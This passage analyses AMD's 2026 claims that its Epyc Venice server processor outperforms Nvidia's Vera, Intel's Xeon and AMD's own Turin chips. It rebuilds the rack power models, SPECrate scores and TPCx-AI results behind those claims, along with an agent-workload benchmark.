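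The comparison with Vera is less direct. Ratings of 600 W for Venice and 450 W for Vera would give a ratio of 1.33, not 1.41, and the same Vera rating would give a ratio of 1.11 for Turin, not 1.18. AMD therefore assumed either a lower Vera rating of about 425 W or lower power consumption by the rest of the Vera server.

Memory could account for the second possibility. NVIDIA puts the power of Vera's memory at less than 30 W, compared with more than 100 W for ordinary DDR5. In July, Nvidia gave a range of 30 to 40 W for fully populated memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. Suppose each Vera has 30 W of memory, each Turin 100 W and each Venice, with a third more memory channels, 133 W. Suppose also that drives, network cards and fans add 300 W to every node:

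- Vera node: 2 × 450 + 2 × 30 + 300 = 1,260 W
- Turin node: 2 × 500 + 2 × 100 + 300 = 1,500 W
- Venice node: 2 × 600 + 2 × 133 + 300 = 1,766 W

The ratios are 1.19 for Turin and 1.40 for Venice, both within 1% of AMD's. The 300 W is a guess, and other combinations would also fit, but the calculation shows that AMD's ratios are compatible with Nvidia's own claims about memory. With these figures, 100 kW would power 79 Vera nodes, 66 Turin nodes or 56 Venice nodes.

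#### How the lead changes with power

If node performance stays at AMD's estimate of 4.65, the lead depends only on the power ratio.

| Assumption | Venice node power ÷ Vera node power | Lead of a Venice rack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of nodes, power ignored | 1.00 | 4.65 |
| Vera node needs 10% more than AMD assumed | 1.28 | 3.63 |
| Processor ratings only | 1.33 | 3.49 |
| AMD's June model | 1.41 | 3.30 |
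| Processors and memory only, with the memory figures above | 1.53 | 3.04 |
| Vera node needs 20% less than AMD assumed | 1.76 | 2.64 |

AMD's power ratio is fairly favorable to Vera, since the processor ratings alone would have given Venice a larger lead. For the racks to perform equally, a Vera node would have to use less than a third of the power in AMD's model. The power figure is therefore a smaller source of doubt than the estimate of Vera's speed.

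Real consumption can differ a great deal from the ratings. AMD's 2025 infographic *Simple Choices Can Unlock Hybrid Cloud Efficiency* lists 800 W at full load for a server with two Epyc 9965 processors, although the processors alone are rated at a combined 1,000 W. It lists 619 W for a Grace server. The figures accompany results from SPECpower, a Java test, and another program could draw more power. If Venice and Vera both stay below their ratings by the same proportion, the ratio does not change, but as of June nobody had measured whether they do.

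At idle, the Grace server used 298 W and the Epyc server used 157 W. AMD's model assumes full load at all times. Services that wait for agents may spend hours well below full load, where the two makers' chips could compare quite differently.

#### Running the processors at lower power

AMD used 450 W for Vera, the top of its 250 to 450 W range. That setting suits a test of top speed but may not be the best one for a rack with limited power. Processors usually do more work per watt at lower clock speeds, because they can also run at a lower voltage.

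AMD's model does not include Vera's 250 W setting or the 400 W version of the 256-core Venice. With the example wattages above, a Vera node at the 250 W setting would need 860 W instead of 1,260 W. The rack could then hold 1.47 times as many nodes, and it would do more total work if each node kept more than 68% of its speed. A node with two 400 W Venice processors would need 1,366 W instead of 1,766 W, and the rack would do more total work if each node kept more than 77% of its speed.

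The choice of rating matters in AMD's later comparisons too. For a July claim about agents per watt of processor power, AMD set the 400 W Venice against Vera at 450 W. With one agent per thread, the calculation is simple:

(512 ÷ 400) ÷ (176 ÷ 450) = 3.27

This result is very close to the June figure of 3.3, but only by coincidence, because the calculation counts threads and doesn't measure speed. The same calculation gives 2.18 for the 600 W Venice that AMD listed as its top model.

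### A check against the Xeon

The Phoronix review, in which one Vera did 1.55 times the work of one Xeon 6980P, provides a direct test of the model. AMD's figures put a Xeon node at 1.46 × 1.18 = 1.72 times a Vera node. Relative to Vera, the Xeon therefore does 1.55 × 1.72 = 2.7 times better in AMD's figures than in the review.

AMD's choice of workloads could explain part of this, since many small jobs can occupy all 128 of the Xeon's cores, compared with 88 in Vera. The difference in core count would matter most if every test in the review had depended on the speed of a single core, which would make a Vera core 1.55 times as fast as a Xeon core. On work that filled all the cores, the Xeon would then gain a factor of 128 ÷ 88 = 1.45. Even then, it would reach only 1.45 ÷ 1.55 = 0.94 times Vera's result, while AMD's model puts it 72% ahead. Many of the review's tests did use a large number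 of cores, so the real effect is smaller.

Other factors must explain the rest. Some programs suit one core design better than another. For instance, Vera's peak memory bandwidth is 1.42 times the Xeon's, which helps a database that scans large tables but does little for a web server that sends out the same small file. The Xeon may also gain more from its second threads, and AMD's estimate of Vera may be too low.

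The individual rows make the last explanation more plausible. In AMD's model, the Xeon's per-node lead over Vera is largest for Java (2.76 times) and the MySQL database (2.35 times), and smallest for Memcached (1.10 times). Yet Java and database programs were among Vera's biggest wins in the review, so the two sets of results differ most on the kinds of software they both cover. They don't contradict each other, because the specific programs differ, but a weak Grace result in AMD's Java and MySQL rows would produce the same pattern.

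The two sources' results would agree more closely if Vera's gain over Grace were larger. If Vera were 2.4 times as fast as Grace on AMD's workloads, the Xeon node's lead would fall from 72% to 17%, and differences between programs could easily explain the remaining gap.

### Cores per rack

AMD's June post also compares racks by number of cores instead of estimated performance. It lists 22,500 cores for a Vera rack, more than 27,000 for a Turin rack and more than 36,000 for a future Venice rack. By these figures, a Venice rack has 1.6 times as many cores as a Vera rack (36,000 ÷ 22,500), compared with 2.08 times in the 100 kW model.

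The two figures differ because the second comparison does not hold power constant. The Vera figure is for Nvidia's own rack of 256 processors, and the Turin figure is for Dell's IR7000 rack. According to Dell's *PowerEdge M7725*, the IR7000 holds 64 or 72 nodes with two processors each. At 384 cores per node, 72 nodes have 27,648 cores. The same 72 nodes with Venice would have 36,864.

| Rack | Processors | Cores | Combined processor ratings |
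|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera rack | 256 | 22,528 | 115 kW |
| Turin in Dell's IR7000 | 144 | 27,648 | 72 kW |
| Venice in a similar rack | 144 | 36,864 | 86 kW |

At full ratings, the Vera processors alone would exceed AMD's limit of 100 kW. The Venice rack would have 1.64 times as many cores, and its processors would draw three quarters as much power, giving it 2.18 times as many cores per watt. Including memory and other components brings this close to the model's 2.08. AMD's density table thus understates its advantage where power is scarce.

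A rack with AMD's 36,000 cores would probably exceed the model's 100 kW limit if it used the 600 W processor. At the example wattages above, 72 Venice nodes would need about 127 kW, and a 100 kW rack would hold only 56 nodes, or 28,672 cores. Dell's rack can supply 127 kW. Dell's *Leading the Charge* gives a range of 33 to 264 kW per rack, and Dell (2025) lists power shelves of 33 kW each, so AMD's 100 kW corresponds to about three shelves.

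Density also depends heavily on the rack chosen. HPE plans a rack with up to 640 Vera processors, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail*. That is 56,320 cores, 1.5 times as many as in the Venice rack, though the processors would need up to 288 kW. Futurum Group pointed out that AMD had left Intel's 288-core Xeon 6+ out of its comparison, and that Intel had proposed a rack with 36,864 cores. Futurum Group called this more than AMD's projected density, but 72 Venice nodes would have the same number of cores.

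Nvidia started the comparison by core count when it advertised more than 22,500 concurrent environments per rack, one for each core. AMD copied the unit into its table as "cores/sandboxes" but concedes in the text that the two are not directly equivalent. A sandbox waiting for a download hardly uses its core, while one compiling a large program could use several. Sandboxes also need memory. Nvidia lists up to 400 TB for its rack and recommends 200 TB, or about 9 GB per core. AMD's density table gives no memory capacity.

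### The argument over the rack as a unit

AMD says it compares processors by the rack because customers plan data centres that way. They have fixed power and cooling and limited floor space, and they want to know how much work they can get from them. Comparing single processors would have given AMD a larger figure, 4.65, but would have ignored the extra power that Venice needs. The rack comparison is more informative on this point, though it reduces AMD's figure by almost a third. In July, AMD repeated the argument in terms of cores, claiming more than twice as many per rack as Vera within the same power limit, NAND Research reported.

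Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* objected that AMD had tested no racks, and that performance does not grow in proportion to the number of nodes because it is limited by the connections between them, heat and power. This is a serious problem for one large program running across the whole rack, but it matters less for AMD's six workloads, in which separate copies of a service exchange little data. Losses that affect both racks equally also cancel out of the ratio. The extra networking equipment might even favour AMD, since the Vera rack has 1.41 times as many nodes and each needs its own network connection.

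Nvidia's main argument is that faster cores finish each sandboxed task sooner, so agents and GPUs spend less time waiting. Suppose an agent alternates between 10 seconds of GPU work and 5 seconds in a sandbox. Cores that are 1.5 times as fast cut the sandbox time to 3.3 seconds and the whole step from 15 seconds to 13.3. Doubling the number of cores in the rack would let more agents run at once, but each step would still take 15 seconds.

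The value of this speed depends on whether the GPU has other work to do while an agent waits. When the GPU serves many users, it can work on other requests, and the loss is small. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, a round of training may have to wait for the slowest sandbox. GPUs are by far the most expensive part of such a system, so a buyer could reasonably accept lower total CPU throughput in exchange for shorter waits. AMD's model does not include the benefit of shorter waits.

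Nvidia advertises over four times the capacity and twice the performance per watt of "traditional x86-based server racks". In AMD's model, a Turin rack has 2.37 times the performance per watt of a Vera rack. If Nvidia was comparing Vera with Turin, the two companies' figures for relative performance per watt differ by a factor of 4.7, but Nvidia's description of the x86 racks is too vague to tell.

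Where floor space is the tighter limit, the relevant measure is performance per rack at whatever power the rack can take. AMD estimates that a Venice node does 4.65 times the work of a Vera node. On that estimate, 72 Venice nodes would do 72 × 4.65 ÷ 128 = 2.6 times the work of Nvidia's 128-node rack, but only 1.05 times the work of HPE's denser rack, which has the equivalent of 320 Vera nodes. Both ratios would be lower if Vera is faster than AMD estimated.

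Buyers also care about cost, which AMD's formula omits. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia had not published a price for Vera or the power consumption of its 256-processor rack.

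## How AMD estimated the speed of Venice itself

AMD had not launched Venice in June either, so it estimated both sides of the comparison. It scaled up results from Grace to estimate Vera's performance. For Venice, it started from its 192-core Epyc 9965, a Turin processor, and estimated that a two-processor Venice node would perform about 1.7 times as well as a two-processor Turin node. AMD's method document bases the 1.7 figure on SPECrate 2017 and "internal testing" but lists no scores.

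This estimate should be more reliable than the one for Vera, because AMD had Venice chips in its own labs. The company had also been quoting the same number for a year.

### A year of 1.7

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at a company event in June 2025 that Venice "delivers 70% more compute performance" than Turin. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC Venice boasts 256 cores and bandwidth galore*, Su also said the first chips had only just come back to the labs, and AMD did not name the workloads behind the figure. At that stage, the estimate was probably based more on simulation and design targets than on finished benchmark runs.

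AMD first stated a basis for its estimate in November 2025, at its Financial Analyst Day. On a slide, McNamara (2025), who heads AMD's server processor business, promised more than 1.3 times Turin's thread density and more than 1.7 times its "Performance & Efficiency". In an endnote, AMD explains that the comparison used SPECrate 2017 integer throughput on two-processor servers with the largest model of each generation. The Turin result was measured, while the Venice result was an internal estimate as of 30 October 2025. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance*, AMD had shown these numbers before.

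AMD later reduced the efficiency gain it had promised. It defined efficiency as the SPECrate projection divided by the processor's rated power, so a 1.7-fold gain in both performance and efficiency would require Venice to have about the same rated power as Turin. But the finished 256-core model's rated power is 20% higher. In a July 2026 sales document for the Epyc 9006 series, AMD claims up to 1.8 times the performance but only 1.5 times the performance per watt.

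When AMD (2026) announced in May that Venice was ramping up production, it gave no performance figure. Tom's Hardware's report on the announcement, *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice* (2026), repeated the earlier 70% projection. Less than three weeks later, AMD used that number as an input to the rack model. AMD mentions internal testing, so it may have confirmed the number on real chips by then, but it could also have reused the old projection.

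### The factor behind each workload

AMD published only one rounded factor, but its rack results contain a separate one for each workload. Dividing Venice's rack result by Turin's gives the gain for a whole rack. A rack holds fewer Venice nodes, so the gain per node is larger by the ratio of node powers:

Venice node ÷ Turin node = (Venice rack ÷ Turin rack) × (Venice node power ÷ Turin node power)

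For the web server NGINX, the rack results are 3.30 and 2.37, and the node powers are 1.41 and 1.18:

- 3.30 ÷ 2.37 = 1.392
- 1.41 ÷ 1.18 = 1.195
- 1.392 × 1.195 = 1.66

The last column of the table divides each node factor by 1.33, because Venice has a third more cores than Turin.

| Workload | Venice rack ÷ Turin rack | Venice node ÷ Turin node | Implied gain per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 integer | 1.500 | 1.79 | 1.34 |
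| Server-side Java | 1.283 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| NGINX | 1.392 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Redis | 1.390 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Memcached | 1.394 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| MySQL TPROC-C | 1.392 | 1.66 | 1.25 |

Four of the six factors are nearly identical. Multiplying Turin's rack results for NGINX, Redis, Memcached and MySQL by 1.392 gives 3.30, 3.10, 3.47 and 4.05, which match AMD's Venice results to the last digit. AMD does not describe this step, but it appears to have applied one multiplier to Turin's scores on these workloads instead of running four tests on Venice. A web server sending out one small file and a database processing orders strain a machine in different ways, so separate tests of them would be unlikely to agree to within 0.3%. When AMD tested three of these programs on Venice in July, the gains over Turin ranged from 1.54 to 1.62.

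The multiplier may have come from a simple calculation. A third more cores, each doing 25% more work, gives 1.33 × 1.25 = 1.67. The 25% gain per core is plausible. Turin's base clock is 2.25 GHz, according to an endnote in McNamara's presentation, and AMD lists 2.55 GHz for the Epyc 9996, which is 13% higher. The new core design, larger cache and faster memory would have to add another 10%. But base clocks are only a rough guide to the speed a processor holds under load.

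On these four workloads, AMD multiplied Turin's results by 1.66 to estimate Venice's and Grace's results by 1.63 to estimate Vera's. Because the multipliers are nearly equal, the projected lead of a Venice node over a Vera node is only 2% larger than the lead of a Turin node over the Grace Superchip. On Redis, for example, by AMD's figures, Turin's result was 4.3 times Grace's, and Venice's projected result is 4.4 times Vera's. For two thirds of the average, the June claim in effect compares the two companies' previous processors, adjusted for the power of the new ones.

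AMD must have had separate figures for Java and SPECrate, but it does not say why Java gains least. The geometric mean of all six factors is 1.66, which rounds to the 1.7 that AMD states.

An error in this factor moves the final result in direct proportion:

lead of Venice over Vera = 3.30 × true gain over Turin ÷ 1.66

If a Venice node were 1.5 times as fast as a Turin node, the lead would be 2.98. If a Venice core were no faster than a Turin core, and the whole gain came from having more cores, the lead would still be 2.65. The estimate of Vera's speed could contain much larger errors.

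### The SPECrate scores

The SPECrate factor of 1.79 is the ratio of two scores in an endnote to AMD's July launch presentation (AMD, 2026). AMD estimates 4,900 for a server with two Epyc 9996 processors and gives 2,740 for one with two Epyc 9965s. In another endnote, AMD estimates 1,459 for two Veras and cites the published record of 2,510 for two Xeon 6980Ps. Dividing these scores by Vera's, and then by the node powers from June, reproduces AMD's June row to within 1%.

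| Two-processor server | SPECrate 2017 integer | Relative to Vera | Divided by node power | AMD's June rack result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1,459 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Xeon 6980P | 2,510 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| Turin (Epyc 9965) | 2,740 | 1.88 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Venice (Epyc 9996) | 4,900 | 3.36 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

AMD very probably used these scores, or nearly the same ones, in June. They would explain why Turin's lead over both Vera and the Xeon looked too small in that row. Two of AMD's choices worked against its own processors. It entered the Xeon at its published best but Turin at 2,740, which is 15% below the published record of 3,240. It also gave Vera 1,459, although its stated method yields 1,206. AMD cites the June method document for the 1,459, but that calculation would need a Grace score of about 895 instead of Nvidia's 740.

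The low Turin score does make the gain from Turin to Venice look larger. Venice's estimated 4,900 is 79% higher than that score but 51% higher than the published record. AMD's November promise that Venice would deliver "more than 1.7" times Turin's performance also holds only against a score near 2,740. In the same presentation, McNamara cited a published score of 3,100 for the same Turin server, and 1.7 times 3,100 is 5,270, which is more than AMD estimated for Venice eight months later.

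Using the lower score is reasonable, because server makers tune their machines for published records and nobody had yet tuned a Venice server that way. AMD also set both of its processors to "performance determinism", a mode that holds every chip of a model to the same speed instead of letting each run as fast as its power limit allows. Published Venice scores may well exceed 4,900. However, AMD used version 6.0 of its own compiler, AOCC, for Venice and version 5.0 for Turin, so part of the 79% may come from the compiler.

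AMD still called the 4,900 an estimate at launch, although by then it was publishing measured results for other programs. In its July sales document, AMD also repeated its June figure of "up to 3.3X" the compute of Vera in a 100 kW rack and cited the June method.

### Two claims about speed per core

The June post contains a second kind of estimate, for smaller Venice chips. AMD projected that a 64-core Venice would be 27% faster per core than Vera and that a 96-core Venice would be 11% faster. Neither is the 256-core processor in the rack model.

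AMD estimated the SPECrate 2017 score of a two-processor node for each chip, set Vera's node to 1, and adjusted for the number of cores. The 64-core node came out at 0.92 and the 96-core node at 1.21:

- 64 cores: 0.92 × 88 ÷ 64 = 1.27
- 96 cores: 1.21 × 88 ÷ 96 = 1.11

The server with the 27% lead therefore does 8% less work in total than the Vera server. It can be a sensible purchase where software licences are priced per core, or where each job needs a fast core. The lead would not be a reason to choose it if the buyer wants the most work from a server.

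In the method document, AMD adds that the 96-core advantage applies "for the power used by a single core", a phrase the post omits. The calculation contains no power figure.

Both leads depend on the estimate for Vera. If Vera scored 11% higher on SPECrate than AMD assumed, the 96-core chip would have no advantage per core. With the lower Vera score of 1,206, its per-core lead would be 34%.

#### Why the 96-core chip looks too slow

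The 1.11 for the 96-core model is lower than the 1.16 that the rack table implies for the dense 256-core chip. It should be higher, because AMD lists the high-frequency 96-core Epyc 9686F with a base clock a third higher than the 256-core model's and the same amount of L3 cache per core.

Rounding cannot account for the difference. Even with every published figure rounded in the direction that would most reduce it, the 256-core chip comes out at about 1.16 and the 96-core chip at no more than 1.12.

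AMD may have had a slower 96-core model in mind. It did not name one in June, and the Tom's Hardware table of Venice models lists three 96-core models, rated at 400 or 500 W. The 400 W Epyc 9656 reaches only 3.7 GHz, compared with 4.1 GHz for the 256-core chip. But its base clock is higher, at 3.05 GHz compared with 2.55 GHz, and base clocks are the better guide when all cores are busy. A reduced power setting could have lowered the estimate further.

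AMD may also have used different compilers for the two estimates. Its own compiler, AOCC, usually produces higher SPECrate scores on Epyc processors than the general-purpose GCC. If AMD had based the 256-core estimate on AOCC and the 96-core estimate on GCC, the smaller chip would look slower than it is. AMD does not state the compiler for either June figure.

By July the 96-core estimate had changed a lot. In its launch presentation, AMD gives one 96-core Venice a SPECrate 2017 score of 1,350, or 14.1 per core, and one Vera 729.5, or 8.3 per core. Venice's per-core lead is therefore 70%, compared with 11% in the June estimate. Two 256-core chips score 4,900, or 9.6 per core, so the 96-core chip is now clearly faster per core, as its clock speeds would suggest.

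The Vera score is half of the 1,459 for two processors, so only the Venice score was revised. Two 96-core chips at 1,350 each would score 2,700, about 53% more than June's figure of 1,765 (1.21 × 1,459). AMD gives no reason for the increase, and the endnote labels the 96-core chip "9996", the name of the 256-core model. The endnote also compares a Venice score from the AOCC compiler with a Vera score from the GCC 13 compiler, which favours Venice. AMD's estimated lead per core was about 20% when both chips used GCC on the newer SPEC CPU 2026 suite.

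## What the July figure of 1.7 times faster AI performance measured

AMD's June projection that a Venice node would do 1.7 times the work of a Turin node was not about AI in particular. In July, AMD tested the finished chip on a set of programs meant to represent the work around AI agents. One of them, TPCx-AI, also gave a gain of about 1.7:

5,982.91 ÷ 3,458.79 = 1.73

AMD published these scores, measured in AI use cases per minute, on 23 July. The first is for one 256-core Epyc 9996 and the second is for one 192-core Epyc 9965.

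The phrase "up to 1.7x faster AI" is older than this result. It comes from the headline of TechSpot's *AMD's Zen 6 Epyc chip packs 256 cores* (2026), dated 14 July. The article does not name a test. AMD had previewed the launch that month, but according to HotHardware's *AMD's Zen 6 Party Kicks Off This Month With EPYC Venice CPUs*, the only new information was the launch date. The phrase does not appear in AMD's launch press release, its Epyc announcement or the post with the TPCx-AI scores.

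TechSpot probably took AMD's older projection of 70% more performance, which is based on the general-purpose SPECrate test, and applied it to AI. AMD's TPCx-AI result then happened to match, so it supports the headline, but the headline cannot have been based on it.

The July figure is easy to confuse with a similar one on another AMD page. That page compares Turin, not Venice, with Intel's Xeon 6980P and lists a gain of about 1.70 on a test derived from TPCx-AI.

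### What TPCx-AI runs

TPCx-AI comes from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body best known for database benchmarks. It has ten use cases modelled on a retail business, such as grouping customers, forecasting sales, filtering spam, detecting fraud and transcribing speech. For each one, the machine prepares data, trains a model and applies it to new data. Most of this work is conventional machine learning, on a much smaller scale than that of large language models.

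The score, given in AI use cases per minute, combines the times for loading data, training, applying the models and running several jobs at once, and is scaled by the size of the data set. A score of 5,983 therefore does not mean that Venice completed 5,983 use cases in a minute. The ratio of two scores is still meaningful if both machines ran the same data.

AMD used version 2.0.0 of the TPC's software at scale factor 30, or about 30 GB of data. It ran enough copies of the benchmark to occupy every core and reported a median. This setup measures how much work a full machine completes, so a single copy would not necessarily finish 1.73 times as fast. The scores are AMD's own, not audited TPC results.

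In AMD's scheme, TPCx-AI represents the steps in which an agent gathers context, plans, chooses a tool and checks its answer. The match is loose, because agents usually plan with a language model, while TPCx-AI includes work such as training a sales forecast, which agents do not do during a task. AMD justifies the test by saying that it captures AI pipelines with many stages. The post also describes two tests that are closer to an agent's work: splitting text into tokens and running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the processor. But the scores in AMD's endnote for this stage come only from TPCx-AI.

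#### Language models

AMD left the main language model out of the agent benchmark. Its diagram of an agent's work includes a "reasoning" stage that runs on GPUs, but AMD says its post does not cover GPU inference. Putting a Venice processor in a GPU server will not make a chatbot on that server answer 1.7 times as fast.

AMD published two other July figures that do involve language models, and both are higher than 1.7. In the endnotes to its launch presentation, AMD reports that two Epyc 9996 processors without a GPU ran the GPT-OSS-20B model at 1,528 tokens per second, 1.86 times the 824 reached by two Epyc 9965s.

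Memory bandwidth probably explains much of Venice's lead. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text. The 128-core Turin model reached 765 tokens per second, only 7% less than the 192-core model with the same memory. The Xeon 6980P beat both with 1,114 tokens per second, helped by faster memory and perhaps by its built-in matrix instructions. Venice was 1.37 times as fast as the Xeon.

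The second figure concerns a GPU server that keeps some of the model's weights in the host's memory, which the GPU fetches as it runs. AMD tested this with a Turin host and an Nvidia B200 GPU, placing between 6 and 20 GB of a 61 GB model on the host, and found that the PCIe link between the two limited the speed. Venice's PCIe 6 link is twice as fast, so AMD projected a speedup of 1.8 to 1.9 times for a 96-core Venice. It did not measure this with Venice, and a model held entirely in the GPU's memory would gain little from the faster link.

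### The five parts of the agent benchmark

TPCx-AI is one of five parts. AMD divided an agent's work into nine stages, left out the reasoning stage and merged stages that load a processor in similar ways. The table gives the single-processor scores that AMD reported. Graviton5 is a 192-core Arm processor that Amazon rents through its cloud.

| Test | Unit | Xeon 6980P | Graviton5 | Turin (Epyc 9965) | Venice (Epyc 9996) | Venice ÷ Turin |
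|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | Million requests per second | 10.16 | 15.33 | 24.32 | 28.79 | 1.18 |
| TPCx-AI | AI use cases per minute | 1,750 | 2,445 | 3,459 | 5,983 | 1.73 |
| FAISS vector search | Searches per second | 316,069 | 119,179 | 472,079 | 751,453 | 1.59 |
| Databases | Combined score | 2,284,701 | 2,982,203 | 3,867,149 | 6,054,748 | 1.57 |
| Replayed tool calls | Combined score | 1.779 | 2.505 | 2.970 | 4.451 | 1.50 |
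| Geometric mean | Xeon = 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.82 | 2.74 | 1.50 |

Venice averages 1.50 times Turin's performance across the five results, and the best result is 1.73 times. "Up to 1.7x" is accurate as a maximum for this set, but a buyer planning a mixed system should expect something closer to 1.5x.

The **NGINX** web server represents the gateway that receives requests and the stage that streams answers back to users. AMD ran many copies of it, tied each to its own cores and added up the requests they handled.

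**FAISS** is a library for vector search. Software that retrieves documents for an agent often stores each passage as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. AMD searched a standard set of one million vectors for the ten closest matches to each query. The index format compresses each vector to 64 bytes, or about 64 MB in total. That would fit in the 128 MB cache of one Venice chiplet but not in the 32 MB cache of a Turin chiplet, which may account for some of the gain. Searching hundreds of millions of passages would depend more on main memory.

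**The database part** ran in virtual machines with 32 threads each. Every virtual machine ran five tests, in varying order so that no test always had the same neighbours:

- order processing on MySQL
- analytical queries on MySQL
- reads from Redis
- writes to Redis
- a mix of operations on MongoDB, a document database.

AMD combined the five results with a geometric mean. Turin has enough threads for 12 such virtual machines and Venice for 16. If AMD filled both processors with them, each one on Venice did about 17% more work, and the rest of the gain came from running more of them.

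**The tool-call part** comes closest to what an agent does in a sandbox. AMD gave a leading AI model a task, recorded the commands it issued and turned them into a fixed script. Replaying a script means that every processor gets the same work, which would not be true of a live agent, since a model may take a different route each time. There are five scenarios:

- searching and editing files in a software project
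- compressing and comparing text
- signing and verifying data
- editing images
- reading PDF files and preparing them for vector search.

All five ran side by side for 180 seconds at each load level, and AMD added workers until throughput levelled off. The score is a geometric mean of four rates in sessions per second and one in documents per second, so only the ratios between processors are meaningful.

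The tools AMD lists for the software scenario include grep and git but no compiler, although compiling is one of the main jobs Nvidia advertises Vera for. AMD also describes the workers as ordinary processes and does not mention starting an isolated sandbox for each session, which takes time in a real system.

#### How much the weights matter

Counting all five parts equally makes little difference here, because four of the five gains are close together. If each part took an equal share of the processor's time on Turin, Venice would get through the same mix 1.49 times as fast:

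5 ÷ (1/1.18 + 1/1.73 + 1/1.59 + 1/1.57 + 1/1.50) = 1.49

If tool calls took half the time and the other parts shared the rest equally, the result would again be 1.49. It would be much lower only for a system dominated by web serving, dropping to 1.36 if NGINX took half the time.

AMD's other launch tests showed speedups in a similar range. Based on the scores in AMD's endnotes, Venice was 1.53 times as fast as Turin at video encoding with FFmpeg and 1.29 times as fast at encryption with OpenSSL.

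AMD set up all five tests so that network and disk speed would not affect the results, which isolates the processor and is normal for a CPU benchmark. But this leaves out data movement, which the same post argues is often as important to agents as computation. A service that spends most of its time waiting on a remote database would speed up by a factor of less than 1.5 with a faster processor.

### The test conditions

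AMD ran the tests in its own laboratory and dated the results 11 July. Every server had one processor, whereas the June model assumed two. Both Epyc chips ran on AMD's reference boards, not in servers that customers can buy. All the machines used the same version of Ubuntu and the same Linux kernel.

Venice had a third more cores than Turin, a power rating of 600 W instead of 500 W, and 1,024 GB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 614 GB/s.

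These are features of the product, so the comparison is fair for a buyer who wants the fastest chip of each generation, but it does not isolate the improvement in the Zen 6 core. Dividing each gain by 1.33 gives the gain per core, and dividing by 1.2 gives the gain per rated watt.

| Test | Gain over Turin | Per core | Per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | 1.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| TPCx-AI | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
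| FAISS vector search | 1.59 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Databases | 1.57 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Replayed tool calls | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

A Venice core did 30% more work than a Turin core on TPCx-AI, but only 13% more on average. The power column lists rated power because AMD published no power measurements with these tests. At AMD's list prices, Venice costs 24% more than Turin, so on average it does 1.21 times as much work per dollar spent on processors.

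More cores alone would not have produced the TPCx-AI result. AMD also tested the 128-core Epyc 9755, another Turin chip, which scored 2,704. The 192-core Turin chip has 50% more cores but scored only 28% higher. Venice has 33% more cores than the 192-core Turin chip and scored 73% higher. The larger cache, faster memory and changes in the core itself are likely reasons, but AMD did not run the tests that would separate their effects.

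Venice's scores may also improve. AMD tested it with ordinary DDR5 modules rather than the faster MRDIMMs behind its claim of 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The firmware label ends in "RC4", which suggests a release candidate, so a later version could change the scores.

### The Xeon and Graviton5 results

Venice did 2.74 times the work of the Xeon 6980P on average, ranging from 2.4 times on vector search to 3.4 times on TPCx-AI. AMD fitted the Xeon with memory running at 6,400 million transfers a second, although the chip supports 8,800 million. That reduced its peak bandwidth from 845 to 614 GB/s. AMD used the faster memory in its GPT-OSS test, where the Xeon came much closer to Venice. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the faster memory would probably have narrowed the gap on at least some of the five parts.

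Venice was about 2.5 times as fast as Graviton5 on average, but the average would be 2.0 without the vector search test. Venice was 6.3 times as fast on that test and between 1.8 and 2.4 times as fast on the other four. The index format used for vector search relies heavily on vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and AMD's software may have used them less well on an Arm chip like Graviton5. Graviton5 also ran with Amazon's default settings because AMD could only rent it, while AMD tuned the other machines for each test.

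AMD did not test Vera on any of the agent benchmark's five parts, possibly because Nvidia had not yet shipped the chip widely in July. The agent benchmark is therefore not evidence for or against the June claim that a Venice rack does 3.3 times the work of a Vera rack. AMD based its launch claims about Vera's speed on the June estimate, which used the Phoronix review, and on Nvidia's own score on SPEC CPU 2026, a general-purpose test.

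### Checking the June projection with NGINX

NGINX appears in both the agent benchmark and the June model, so the benchmark can test the Venice half of that model. AMD's June table implied that a Venice node would serve 1.66 times as many web requests as a Turin node, but the July measurement was 1.18 times.

In June, AMD gave a Turin rack an NGINX score of 2.37, with Vera set to 1, and a Venice node 1.195 times the power of a Turin node. Replacing the projected gain with the measured one gives a new score for the Venice rack:

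2.37 × 1.184 ÷ 1.195 = 2.35

Venice's NGINX score falls from 3.30 to 2.35, about the same as Turin's 2.37. On this workload, a buyer with 100 kW would gain no performance by replacing Turin with Venice, because each Venice node's higher power draw cancels its extra speed. Since NGINX is one of six workloads, the average lead over Vera falls only from 3.30 to 3.12.

#### A second NGINX result

AMD tested NGINX again for its launch presentation, in a test it dates 20 July, and got a very different result. The web servers ran in virtual machines, with one copy for every eight threads.

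| Processor | First test (million requests per second) | Second test (million requests per second) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 10.16 | 10.53 | +4% |
| Graviton5 | 15.33 | 15.93 | +4% |
| Turin (Epyc 9965) | 24.32 | 24.91 | +2% |
| Venice (Epyc 9996) | 28.79 | 38.45 | +34% |

Venice's gain over Turin rises to 1.54. In the June formula, that produces a rack score of 3.06, much nearer to the projected 3.30.

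The other three processors' scores hardly changed, so something specific to Venice must have held it back in the first test or helped it in the second. Venice's second score is 1.34 times its first, and it has 1.33 times as many cores as Turin. A first run that kept only 192 of the 256 cores busy would produce almost exactly this pattern, which could have happened if AMD reused a script written for Turin. The early firmware or the Linux kernel could also have caused a bottleneck. AMD published both results at the launch and does not explain the difference.

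The second result is probably the better guide to what Venice can do, because a web server should not run 11% slower per core on a newer design with more cache and a higher base clock. Using 1.54 instead of 1.18 would raise the average gain in the five-part benchmark from 1.50 to 1.58, and TPCx-AI would still show the largest gain of the five.

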